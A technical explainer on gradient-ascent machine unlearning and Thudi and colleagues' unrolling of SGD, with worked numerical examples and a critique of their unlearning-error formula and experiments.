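# Gradient-ascent unlearning and the unrolling of SGD: what they guarantee and where they fail

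## Removing a training example's influence

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015, and much of the early work had a legal motive. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to the erasure of their personal data, but deleting a record from a database does not change a neural network that has already learned from it. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts bankruptcy risk. An attacker who can establish that someone's record was in the training data may thereby learn that person's bankruptcy history. Other reasons to remove an example's influence are that it was mislabeled, is out of date, or was added deliberately to poison the dataset.

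Training lowers the model's error on an example, and gradient ascent tries to undo this by raising the error again. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) describes the method as simple and widely used. Whether it works depends a good deal on what "removing the influence" means.

### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, which one can write together as a single long vector w. The loss L measures how badly the model does on an example. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label: a model that gives the right answer 99% has a loss of 0.01, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.3. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in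 the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training goes the other way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their average loss at the current weights, and steps against it:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ; Bₜ)

Here Bₜ is the batch at step t, and the learning rate η scales the step. Training usually makes many passes over the data, so each example's gradient is added to the updates many times, each time computed at different weights. How much those gradients differ depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the weights move by a small amount v, the gradient changes by roughly Hv. The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight, so a model with a million weights has one with a trillion entries, and people nearly always approximate it.

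Suppose some training examples must be removed. They form the forget set, F, and the remaining examples form the retain set, R. The retrained model is the result of training from scratch on R alone. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) calls this the undisputed baseline for exact unlearning. Because the retrained model was never trained on F, no further argument is needed to show that F left no trace in it. But every deletion request requires a full training run, which, as *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) notes, becomes prohibitive when datasets are large or requests are frequent. Approximate methods instead start from the existing weights and try to get close to the retrained model with much less computation.

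Two recent papers question whether retraining should be the standard for unlearning. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that perfect retraining can endanger people who did not ask for deletion. For certain tasks, an adversary who controls a small number of data points can reconstruct almost the whole dataset only by issuing deletion requests, even though the same tasks are secure when nobody deletes anything. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues more broadly that treating retraining as an unquestioned standard reduces unlearning to approximating it. Neither objection helps gradient ascent, which is usually justified as an approximation of the retrained model.

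### Ascent and its variants

The basic update takes the trained weights w and moves them up the slope of the forget-set loss:

w′ = w + β ∇L(w; F)

The step size is β. This update differs from a step of SGD only in its sign and the choice of data. Plain ascent repeats it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which deals with language models, argues that because the original model was trained by minimising the loss on the forget and retain sets together, maximising the loss on the forget set should approximately "revert" that part of the training.

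This approximation can be poor because the update uses the gradient at the final weights, whereas training subtracted gradients at all the weights along the way, and these can be very different. For example, a ten-class classifier initially assigns the correct label a probability of about 10%, which leaves a shortfall of 0.9 for training to correct. If the probability ends at 99%, the shortfall is 0.01, and the example's push on the model's output for the correct label is ninety times smaller. Adding back a gradient of that size does not undo the training updates, and a larger β can correct the length of the step but not its direction.

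The literature traces the method to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), which used it as a baseline under the name Negative Gradient. Later papers shortened the name to NegGrad and generally take it to mean ascent on the forget set alone. The caption to the main results in *Eternal Sunshine* describes it that way too, but the appendix, which gives the settings, describes a mixture of ascent and descent. The model was trained on the complete dataset, with the gradients of the forget-set examples multiplied by −1 and the loss capped at chance level so that it could not diverge.

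Descent-ascent makes the mixture explicit. Each update, or each round of updates, raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set:

w′ = w − η ∇L(w; R) + β ∇L(w; F)

The descent term is meant to repair the damage that ascent does to everything else the model has learned. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, NegGrad+, as a stronger baseline and tuned the balance between the two terms. Other versions take some ascent steps and then some descent steps in each epoch (one pass over the data).

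Amnesiac unlearning, which Graves and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks similar and works differently. The model's owner keeps a log during training of which examples were in which batch and of the change Δₜ that each batch made to the weights. The final weights are then simply the starting weights plus the sum of all the logged changes. When a deletion request comes in, the owner subtracts the changes from every batch that contained the example:

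w′ = w − Σ Δₜ, summed over the affected batches

This computes no new gradients, so the problem of evaluating them at the wrong weights does not arise in the same form. But a batch update mixes the deleted example with the rest of the batch, so subtracting it also removes some of the retain set's contribution. Graves and colleagues point out a deeper problem themselves. If a model trains on three batches in turn and the second update is then subtracted, the result differs from a model trained only on the first and third, because the third update started from weights that the second had already moved. They argue that the effect stays small when few batches are involved, and suggest a little fine-tuning when there are more. A full log must also store the change to every weight for every batch, which they think usually costs less than retraining.

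Papers do not always distinguish these methods. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) credits "gradient ascent" to Graves and colleagues and describes it as replaying stored gradients in reverse, which is amnesiac unlearning. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which method each paper means by the term. The theory of single-gradient unlearning also starts from the difference between a logged update and a fresh gradient, using an expansion of SGD around its starting weights.

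### Three meanings of forgetting

When people say that a model has forgotten an example, they may mean that the model now does badly on it, that an attacker can no longer tell it was in the training data, or that the model is the same as one that never saw it. Gradient ascent is designed to achieve the first by raising the model's loss on the example, and people often take success there as evidence of the other two.

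A model can unlearn a photo and still classify it correctly. Suppose a user asks for their cat's picture to be removed from the training set of an image classifier, and the retain set still contains thousands of other cats. A model retrained without the photo will still label it a cat, probably with high confidence, so this is the correct outcome of unlearning. If gradient ascent pushes the original model until it misclassifies the photo, the result is probably further from the retrained model than the original was.

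In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one class from each of two image datasets and retrained models without them. The retrained models got only 15.3% of the removed images wrong on a dataset of celebrity faces, and 19.3% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Error reached 100% only when they removed an entire class, which left the retrained model no examples of it to generalise from. In the 100-image runs, models trained with the negative-gradient baseline still classified every removed image correctly after ten epochs, so their error was too low to match that of the retrained models.

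*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses a photo of a cat mislabelled "chair" to explain memorisation. It defines memorisation, following Feldman, as the probability that a model predicts an example's label after training with that example, minus the probability after training without it. The difference is close to one for the mislabelled photo, because a model trained without it would not predict "chair", and close to zero for an ordinary photo of a cat labelled "cat". Unlearning the mislabelled photo should therefore raise its loss a great deal, while unlearning the ordinary one should hardly change the model. The right amount of ascent varies from example to example, and the forget-set loss alone is not enough to determine it.

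For some uses, high loss is the goal. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on the application. If the forget set records a bias or a wrong fact, the owner wants the model never to give those answers again, even if a retrained model would. Triantafillou and colleagues go further and propose separate terms. They use "untraining" for removing the effect of training on specific examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent, including what the model learned of it from examples outside the forget set. *Position* (2026) would use "machine unlearning" only where the comparison is with retraining, and another term for changes in behaviour. These distinctions are sensible, though usage has not settled. Gradient ascent is claimed to remove the influence of training data, which is "untraining", so the claim should be judged against a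 retrained model.

Hiding the example from an attacker is a more demanding aim than raising the model's loss on it. In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's behaviour to predict whether a given example was in its training data. This works because models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on. In a simple version described by Kurmanji and colleagues, the attacker collects the unlearned model's losses on forgotten examples and on unseen test examples, trains a small classifier to separate the two groups, and tests it on held-out losses. Accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. In a stronger version, LiRA, the attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the example and some without, and fits a bell curve to each group's confidence on the example. The attacker then checks which curve better explains the confidence of the model under attack. Kurmanji and colleagues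 adapted LiRA to unlearning by having the attacker run the unlearning method on the shadow models too.

An attacker of this kind can exploit a loss that is too high just as well as one that is too low. Kurmanji and colleagues found this problem in their own method, SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. On one network, with 100 images of a single CIFAR-10 class to forget, the simple attack was right 65% of the time against the original model and 54% against a retrained one. Against SCRUB it was right 78% of the time, so unlearning had made the forgotten images easier to identify. Golatkar and colleagues had already called this the "Streisand effect", after the way that attempts to suppress something draw attention to it. Going back to an earlier checkpoint, where the error on the forget set was near the error on similar images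 held out of training, reduced the attack's accuracy to 59%.

Even if a membership inference attack fails completely, the unlearned model may still differ from a retrained one. The attack may just be weak, and Kurmanji and colleagues complain that earlier unlearning papers relied on attacks well behind the state of the art. Thudi and colleagues also point out that membership inference sometimes wrongly classifies the deleted example as part of a retrained model's training data. When that happens, a method that lowers the attack's score for that example makes the unlearned model less like the retrained one. However, if nobody can distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one, no attack can do better against the unlearned model than against the retrained one.

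### Comparing distributions of models

There is no single retrained model to compare an unlearned model with. SGD starts from random weights and visits the data in random order, so two runs on the same retain set end with different weights. Thudi and colleagues add that even with the same starting weights and data order, floating-point rounding can lead to different final weights. An unlearned model may therefore have removed the example's influence even if its weights don't match those of a particular retrained model.

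Exact unlearning means that training followed by unlearning produces the same distribution of models as retraining without the example. This can refer to the distribution of the models' weights or only of their input-output behaviour, and Thudi and colleagues treat these as separate definitions. Identical distributions of weights guarantee identical distributions of behaviour, but the reverse is not true because different weights can compute the same function.

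Approximate unlearning lets the distributions differ by a stated amount. The usual measure comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can reveal about any one record in its input, and Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) brought it to unlearning in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. The unlearned and retrained models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

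P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

P(retrained model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned model in S) + δ

S can be any set, such as all the weight settings under which the model is at least 95% sure that the photo shows a cat. Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Delta is, loosely, the probability that this limit fails, and should be tiny. When both are zero, the distributions are identical, which is exact unlearning. Guo and colleagues stated the definition for the removal of one example. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) require it for every possible forget set and allow comparison with any suitable reference procedure that uses only the retain set.

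Because ε is in an exponent, the guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. Suppose δ = 0 and an event happens to 1% of retrained models. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so the event must happen to between 0.90% and 1.11% of unlearned models. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the event could happen to 99.99% of unlearned models, or to one in two million, without violating the definition.

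The same parameter limits what an attacker can do. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) derives a ceiling on the advantage of any test that tries to tell the two kinds of model apart, where the advantage is one minus the sum of the test's two error rates:

advantage ≤ 1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

With δ = 0, this comes to 5% at ε = 0.1. If a coin toss decides whether the attacker gets an unlearned or a retrained model, even the best possible attacker can identify which one it is at most 52.5% of the time. Raising δ to 0.01 would raise the bound from 5% to about 6%. At ε = 10 the bound is 99.99%, which rules out almost nothing. An unlearning method with ε = 10 may still work well, but the guarantee is no evidence that it does.

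Gradient ascent on its own provides no value of epsilon. Sarmasarkar and colleagues class it, along with descent-ascent, as a heuristic with no formal guarantee. Certified methods typically bound the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, then add enough random noise to hide the remaining difference. Even bounding this distance is hard for ascent, because it requires working out how the deleted example affected the weights at every step of SGD.

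## Expanding SGD around its starting weights

An example in the first batch changes w₁, which changes the gradient at every later step, including steps whose batches do not contain the example. Thudi and colleagues deal with this by rewriting the final weights using only derivatives at the starting weights, w₀. In this form, part of the example's effect is a separate term that takes little computation to subtract, while the rest is mixed with the effects of the other data.

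### From two steps to t steps

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on batch Bᵢ and Hᵢ its Hessian, both at w₀. The first two steps of SGD are

w₁ = w₀ − η g₀

w₂ = w₁ − η ∇L(w₁; B₁)

The second gradient is the difficult one, because SGD computes it at w₁. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point using its derivatives at that point. Expanding the gradient around w₀ and keeping only the first correction gives

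∇L(w₁; B₁) ≈ g₁ + H₁(w₁ − w₀) = g₁ − η H₁g₀

Substituting this into the second step gives

w₂ ≈ w₀ − η(g₀ + g₁) + η² H₁g₀

The last term is the first batch's effect on the second batch's gradient. Repeating the substitution for a third step gives

w₃ ≈ w₀ − η(g₀ + g₁ + g₂) + η²(H₁g₀ + H₂g₀ + H₂g₁) − η³ H₂H₁g₀

There is now one η² term for each pair of steps, in which the later step's Hessian multiplies the earlier step's gradient. The η³ term links all three steps. For t steps, Thudi and colleagues write

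wₜ ≈ w₀ − η Σ gᵢ + Σ f(i)

where the first sum runs from i = 0 to t − 1, the second from i = 1 to t − 1, and

f(i) = −η Hᵢ (−η Σ gⱼ + Σ f(j)), with both sums over j < i and f(0) = 0

The expression in brackets estimates wᵢ − w₀, the distance and direction the weights have moved by step i. So f(i) corrects step i for not starting at w₀.

The order of the data doesn't affect the first sum, which only adds up gradients at w₀. It does affect the second, because swapping the first two batches replaces H₁g₀ with H₀g₁, which is usually a different vector.

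The expansion predates its use in unlearning. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) derived it for a single epoch to explain why larger learning rates can improve test accuracy, and *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations* (2025) derives it again to study data ordering. Smith and colleagues point out that, to first order, an epoch of SGD is the same as one step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, with the learning rate multiplied by the number of batches. The first sum in the expansion therefore describes training as a single large step from w₀.

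That description is accurate only if the learning rate times the number of steps is small. Smith and colleagues call this "an extreme approximation" even for one epoch, because an epoch usually has many batches. Thudi and colleagues apply the expansion to much longer runs, such as 7,812 steps over five epochs, for which a learning rate of 0.01 would give a product of about 78.

Keeping only the first correction to each gradient also leaves out the third derivatives of the loss, which start to contribute at η³. The recursion therefore gives the η² terms correctly but only some of the η³ terms. For a quadratic loss, the expansion is exact because the third derivatives are zero.

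The derivation assumes plain SGD with a constant learning rate. In their experiments, Thudi and colleagues turned off learning-rate schedules, momentum and data augmentation. Augmentation would have put several altered copies of the example to be forgotten into the training data. The starting weights can be random or come from a pretrained model, but with a pretrained model the expansion covers only the influence of data seen after that point.

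### Single-gradient unlearning

Suppose the example to forget is x*. In a batch of b examples, it contributes 1/b of the average gradient, and over m epochs it appears m times. The first sum therefore contains m identical contributions from x*, all with the gradient at w₀. Single-gradient unlearning adds them back to the final weights:

w′ = wₜ + (ηm/b) ∇L(w₀; x*)

Applying this formula takes one gradient computation, however long the training run was. It looks like one step of gradient ascent with step size β = ηm/b, except that it uses the gradient at w₀ instead of at the final weights, so the model's owner must have kept w₀. The derivation supplies the step size, which someone using ascent would otherwise have to tune.

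In the experiments that measure verification error, the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, Thudi and colleagues compute the gradient at the final weights instead of at w₀, which makes the update an ordinary ascent step. The expansion does not justify this change. For the ten-class classifier described earlier, the gradient at the final weights is far too small to undo the training updates. Using the gradient at w₀ would overcorrect, because it amounts to assuming that the example's gradient was as large in the last epoch as in the first.

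### A three-step example

A model with a single weight is enough to see what each version does. Let the loss on a data point x be (w − x)²/2. The gradient is w − x and the Hessian is 1, so each step moves w some of the way towards x. Start at w₀ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and train on the points 4, 1 and 1 in that order, one per batch:

w₁ = 0 − 0.1 × (0 − 4) = 0.4

w₂ = 0.4 − 0.1 × (0.4 − 1) = 0.46

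w₃ = 0.46 − 0.1 × (0.46 − 1) = 0.514

The point to forget is the 4. Retraining on the two 1s alone moves the weight to 0.1 and then to 0.19, so perfect unlearning would change it from 0.514 to 0.19.

The gradient of the forgotten point at w₀ is −4. Adding 0.1 times this gradient to the trained weight gives 0.114, which overshoots the retrained weight by 0.076. Amnesiac unlearning would give the same result here, because the forgotten point came first in training, so its logged update started from w₀.

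The expansion accounts for the whole error of single-gradient unlearning. The three gradients at w₀ are −4, −1 and −1, so the first sum moves the weight to 0.6. The η² terms subtract 0.09 and the η³ term adds 0.004, so the second sum is −0.086 and the final weight is 0.514. This is exact because the loss is quadratic. For the retrained model, the first sum is 0.2 and the second is −0.01. Single-gradient unlearning removes the forgotten point's 0.4 from the first sum but leaves its contribution to the second, which is −0.086 − (−0.01) = −0.076.

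The overshoot happens because later steps shrink the difference the 4 made to the weight. Each later step closes a tenth of the gap between the weight and 1, which also reduces that difference by a tenth. After two such steps, the original difference of 0.4 has shrunk to 0.324, so subtracting the full 0.4 removes too much.

Using the gradient at the final weights happens to do better. That gradient is 0.514 − 4 = −3.486, and adding back a tenth of it gives 0.165, an error of 0.025. The gradient is smaller because the model has moved towards the 4, while the true influence is smaller because later steps have partly erased it. These are different effects that happen to be similar in size here.

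If the 4 comes last instead, the advantage disappears. Training ends at 0.571 and retraining still gives 0.19. Adding back the gradient at w₀ gives 0.171, an error of 0.019, while adding back the gradient at the final weights gives 0.228, an error of 0.038. No later steps reduce the 4's influence, so the smaller correction, from the final weights, removes too little of it.

Both versions do worse after longer training. If a model trains on the 4 once and then on 1s for 49 steps, its weight ends at 0.9966. Retraining on the 1s alone gives 0.9943, so the 4's influence has almost vanished without any unlearning. But adding back the gradient at w₀ still subtracts 0.4 and leaves the weight at 0.597, while using the gradient at the final weights leaves it at 0.696. Both results are much further from the retrained weight than the model was before unlearning.

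### The cost of removing the Hessian terms

Since the error comes from the second sum, an obvious improvement would be to remove the forgotten example's terms from that sum too. Thudi and colleagues argue that this costs too much, and they support the claim by counting only the η² terms. Each of these has the form Hᵢgⱼ, with j earlier than i. Suppose the example appears at step i*, counting from zero. Its Hessian multiplies the gradients of the i* steps before it. Its gradient is multiplied by the Hessian of each of the t − 1 − i* steps after it. The total is

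i* + (t − 1 − i*) = t − 1

wherever in the run the example appeared. An example that appears again in later epochs adds more.

Each term is a Hessian-vector product, which standard software can compute without building the Hessian. The software differentiates the gradient along the chosen direction, which takes the same order of work as computing a gradient. In the ICLR Blogposts article *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) timed the operation on an image network and two transformers. In the JAX library, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers. With one example per batch, t − 1 of these products would therefore take longer than the t gradients of the original training run, so the owner might as well retrain.

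However, this count overstates the work for training runs of many epochs. Every Hessian in the expansion is evaluated at w₀, so a retained example has the same Hessian each time it appears. A single pass over the dataset can therefore combine the products of those Hessians with the forgotten example's gradient, weighting each retained example by how often it appeared after the forgotten one. The products that involve the forgotten example's own Hessian can also be combined, because the gradients can be summed before multiplying by that Hessian. For an 80-epoch run, the total computation would be equivalent to a few epochs of training.

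The stronger objection is that the η² terms may not be worth removing. Thudi and colleagues treat them as the dominant part of the second sum because η is usually well below 1, which makes η³ smaller than η². But the number of terms grows with each power. There are t(t − 1)/2 pairs of steps and t(t − 1)(t − 2)/6 triples, so in a long run the triples can outweigh the pairs. In the 50-step example, the forgotten point's influence is

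0.4 × (1 − 4.9 + 11.8 − 18.4 + …) ≈ 0.0023

Removing both terms would mean subtracting 0.4 × (1 − 4.9) = −1.56 from the weight, where the 1 comes from the first sum and the 4.9 from the η² terms. That would raise the weight to 2.56, when the target is 0.9943. The second-order correction therefore leaves an error several times larger than the first-order one did. In *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead take the derivatives at the weights that training passed through.

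### The formula for unlearning error

Thudi and colleagues leave the second sum in place and estimate its size instead. The result is the unlearning error, e, a stand-in for verification error that requires no retrained model. The derivation starts from the η² terms alone:

η² Σ Hᵢ (g₀ + g₁ + … + gᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to t − 1

The next approximation removes the dependence on order. If the data come in random order, the first i gradients should add up, on average, to i/t of the total. Thudi and colleagues write this average as i(wₜ − w₀)/t, which replaces the individual gradients with the overall change in the weights.

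The Hessians are then replaced by a single number. A matrix can lengthen a vector by at most its largest singular value, σ, which for a Hessian is the steepest curvature in any direction. Using the largest σ from any step, and adding up the lengths of the terms as if they all pointed the same way, gives a ceiling:

η² · (‖wₜ − w₀‖ / t) · σ · (1 + 2 + … + (t − 1))

The numbers in the last bracket add up to (t² − t)/2. Because this ceiling can be very loose, Thudi and colleagues finally replace the largest σ with the average over the run, σ_avg, which they can estimate by computing it only every few steps:

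e = η² · (‖wₜ − w₀‖ / t) · σ_avg · (t² − t)/2

This simplifies to η² σ_avg ‖wₜ − w₀‖ (t − 1)/2. The original training run provides all of these quantities, so the owner can compute e before anyone asks for a deletion. The formula gives zero after a single step or when the loss has no curvature, and in those cases adding back the gradient at w₀ is exact. It also suggests that training for fewer steps, or keeping the weights closer to where they started, would make later unlearning easier. Thudi and colleagues propose a training penalty based on this idea.

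### Testing the formula

For the three-step example, the formula gives

e = 0.01 × (0.514/3) × 1 × 3 ≈ 0.005

The verification error is 0.076, about fifteen times larger. Most of the gap comes from a mistake in the step that replaced the gradients with the change in the weights. To first order, the weights move by −η times the sum of the gradients, so the sum of the gradients is

g₀ + g₁ + … + gₜ₋₁ ≈ −(wₜ − w₀)/η

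In the example, the gradients add up to −6 and the change in the weight is 0.514. Dividing by the learning rate gives −5.14, which is close. The published derivation uses 0.514 itself, without the division. The minus sign does not matter once lengths are taken, but the missing factor of 1/η does. With it restored, the formula becomes

e = η σ_avg ‖wₜ − w₀‖ (t − 1)/2

and gives 0.051 for the example.

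Rescaling the loss confirms that the factor is missing. Multiplying the loss by ten and dividing the learning rate by ten leaves every SGD step unchanged, so the final weights and the verification error also stay the same. The curvature is ten times larger and η² is a hundred times smaller, so the published e falls to a tenth of its value, while the corrected e does not change.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, repeat the derivation for networks with some weights pruned. They make the same substitution and also get η². They use the result to argue that pruning reduces the error. A constant factor affects neither that argument at a fixed learning rate nor correlations between e and verification error across runs that share a learning rate. It does affect the size of e and any comparison between runs with different learning rates.

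Even with the factor restored, e is not an upper bound. The table gives e with and without the factor for each of the three possible positions of the forgotten point, and for the 50-step run. The verification errors are measured after adding back the gradient at w₀.

| Training run | Verification error | e as published | e with 1/η restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.076 | 0.005 | 0.051 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.054 |
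| 1, 1, 4 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.057 |
| 4, then 49 ones | 0.398 | 0.244 | 2.442 |

The corrected estimate is too low in the first row and too high in the others. As the 4 moves from first to last, the verification error falls by three quarters and e rises slightly. The formula cannot reflect the order because its derivation averaged over it. When the 4 comes first, the early gradients add up to much more than their expected share, which the estimate does not account for. In the 50-step run, the corrected estimate is about six times too high because the higher-order terms it leaves out cancel most of the η² terms.

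Another reason for e to be too high is that it estimates the whole second sum, though only the terms involving the forgotten example contribute to the verification error. Jia and colleagues describe the sum as the gap between the unlearned and retrained models, but the retrained model has a second sum of its own, and most of the terms appear in both. If the forgotten example appears once, the terms involving it are two of the three η² terms in a three-step run, and 999 of 499,500, or one in 500, in a run of 1,000 steps.

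The formula has no term for the forgotten example, so a mislabelled photo and an ordinary one from the same training run get the same e, even if removing the first changes the model far more than removing the second. The formula is better suited to comparing training runs, which is how Thudi and colleagues mainly use it. They report that runs with a higher e tend to have a higher verification error.

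## How well the unlearning error predicts distance from a retrained model

In 2021, Thudi and colleagues tested the unlearning error on networks that were fairly small even then. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes instead of ten. They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. They found high correlations between unlearning error and verification error, partly because of how the experiments were designed.

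### How the tests worked

Each test started from a base model, which had trained on the full dataset for anywhere from zero to 80 epochs. The rest of the procedure was as follows:

1. Train the base model for t more steps, on batches 1 to t, to get the trained model.
2. Compute e for those t steps, using the base model's weights as w₀.
3. Go back to the base model and train it on batches 2 to t only. This comparison model stands in for the retrained model.
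4. Compute the gradient of the loss on batch 1 at the trained model's weights, multiply it by η/b, and add it to those weights to get the unlearned model.
5. Measure the distance between the unlearned model and the comparison model, which is the verification error.

The table gives the Pearson correlations between e and verification error. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

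| What varied | Model and data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps, from random weights | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.934 |
| Number of steps, after 80 epochs | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.967 |
| Strength of a training penalty | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 |
| Strength of a training penalty | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| Strength of a training penalty | DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.998 |
| Whole training setup | Both image networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 |
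| Whole training setup | Both image networks, CIFAR-100 | 0.88 |
| Whole setup, with amnesiac unlearning | CIFAR-10 | 0.91 |
| Whole setup, with amnesiac unlearning | CIFAR-100 | 0.81 |

The comparisons of whole setups cover 160 combinations of network, dataset, batch size, penalty strength and pretraining length, and 104 combinations for amnesiac unlearning. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the unlearning error e is a good proxy for verification error and that people could use it to compare how well different architectures unlearn.

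### A penalty that keeps weights near their start

Training for fewer steps lowers e almost proportionally but also makes the model less accurate. Thudi and colleagues therefore tried to reduce another term in the formula, the distance ‖wₜ − w₀‖ between the initial and final weights.

They began with weight decay, a standard technique that penalises large weights. It pulls the weights towards zero, while a low e requires them to stay near w₀. For example, a weight that decays from 5 to 1 adds a change of 4 to the distance. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from random weights, the strongest decay raised e from 148 to 2,093. The results were erratic, though. After 40 epochs of pretraining, the same decay lowered e from 153 to 101 and raised accuracy from 76.9% to 81.3%, while a decay one tenth as strong raised e to 190.

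Their own proposal, the standard-deviation penalty, acts on the model's outputs. A classifier gives each class a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. The usual loss always falls a little further if the correct class's score pulls further ahead of the others, so it has no minimum at any finite set of scores, and the weights keep moving. The penalty adds the standard deviation of the scores, multiplied by a strength γ:

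loss = −log(probability of correct label) + γ × (standard deviation of scores)

With two classes, the standard deviation is half the gap between the scores. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, for γ below 1, the loss on a single example is lowest when the correct label has a probability of 1 − γ/2. This probability is 95% at γ = 0.1, which requires a gap of 2.9, and 75% at γ = 0.5, which requires a gap of 1.1. Thudi and colleagues show that if a linear classifier starts with equal scores, the shortest change in weights that reaches the minimum is proportional to this gap. A stronger penalty therefore puts the minimum closer to the starting weights. This explanation fits their measurements on ResNet-18, where the penalty greatly reduced the distance the weights moved but had little effect on the average curvature.

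On the image networks, reducing e also lowered accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after ten epochs of pretraining, γ = 5 reduced e from 132.5 to 98.3 and accuracy from 77.1% to 73.2%. At γ = 20, e fell to 11.5, but accuracy was only 34.7%. For VGG-19, γ = 5 reduced e by 20% and accuracy by only half a percentage point. These accuracies probably describe the base models, before the last t steps, because networks with no pretraining are at chance level in the same results.

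The benefit often faded as pretraining went on. After 30 epochs, γ = 5 lowered e for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 by only 4%. On CIFAR-100 after 50 epochs, the strongest penalty raised e from 221 to 255. Thudi and colleagues attribute the fading to convergence, because a base model that has nearly finished training will not move far anyway.

DistilBERT gave the best results:

| Penalty strength γ | Accuracy on test reviews | Verification error | e | e divided by verification error |
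|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 4.35 | 85.1 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 92.5% | 4.27 | 85.9 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 3.43 | 71.7 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 1.57 | 32.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 92.1% | 0.57 | 8.9 | 16 |
| 1.25 | 87.2% | 0.43 | 5.6 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 85.0% | 0.48 | 2.6 | 5 |

At γ = 1, verification error is 87% lower than without the penalty, and accuracy is almost the same. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it can stay the same even when the model becomes much less confident. In the two-class calculation above, γ = 1 puts the minimum at equal scores, where the model would give each class a probability of 50%. Whether 0.57 is close enough to support a formal guarantee depends on how much noise the owner adds.

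The table also shows that e is an inaccurate estimate of the distance, despite the correlation of 0.998. In the first four rows, e is about 20 times the verification error, and restoring the missing factor of 1/η would make e even larger. The ratio falls to about 5 in the last row, where e drops by half and verification error rises slightly.

### Why some correlation was inevitable

Verification error and e both rise with the number of steps. Because e rises almost linearly, anything that grows steadily during training will correlate strongly with it. The step count alone would probably have predicted verification error about as well as the formula did. The correlations of 0.934 and 0.967 are therefore weak evidence for the formula, especially because each comes from repeated measurements during training, which are not independent.

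Something similar happens when the penalty varies. The trained model and the comparison model both start from the base model, so if neither moves more than a distance of 1 from it, they cannot end up more than 2 apart. A penalty that keeps the weights near the base model therefore limits verification error, whether or not the theory of unrolling is correct. It also lowers e, which is proportional to the distance the weights move. If the penalty prevents all learning, both errors are zero. Runs with very strong penalties come close to this, and their points near the origin help produce a high correlation.

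The comparison of 160 setups is better evidence because it includes different architectures and batch sizes. But it also mixes penalised and unpenalised runs, and both errors tend to be lower in the penalised ones. Thudi and colleagues do not list the learning rate among the settings they varied, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal the missing factor of 1/η. A more demanding test would check whether the curvature term adds anything, by comparing how well e and ‖wₜ − w₀‖ alone predict verification error.

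The unlearning error e does not account for when the forgotten example appeared in training. The tests could not reveal this because the forgotten batch was always the first one trained on after the base model.

### The comparison model had already seen the data

In all 160 setups, the base model had trained for 10 to 80 epochs on the full dataset, which included the forgotten batch's examples. The comparison model had therefore already trained on each of those examples at least ten times, and skipping one more batch does not make it a model trained only on the retain set. The base model for DistilBERT had likewise trained on the reviews for three epochs.

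Starting from random weights avoids this problem, but the comparison model may still have trained on the examples it was supposed to exclude. The procedure removes only batch 1, and one of the runs from random weights lasted five epochs. The published steps do not include removing batch 1's examples from the later epochs. If those epochs included them, the comparison model trained on them four times.

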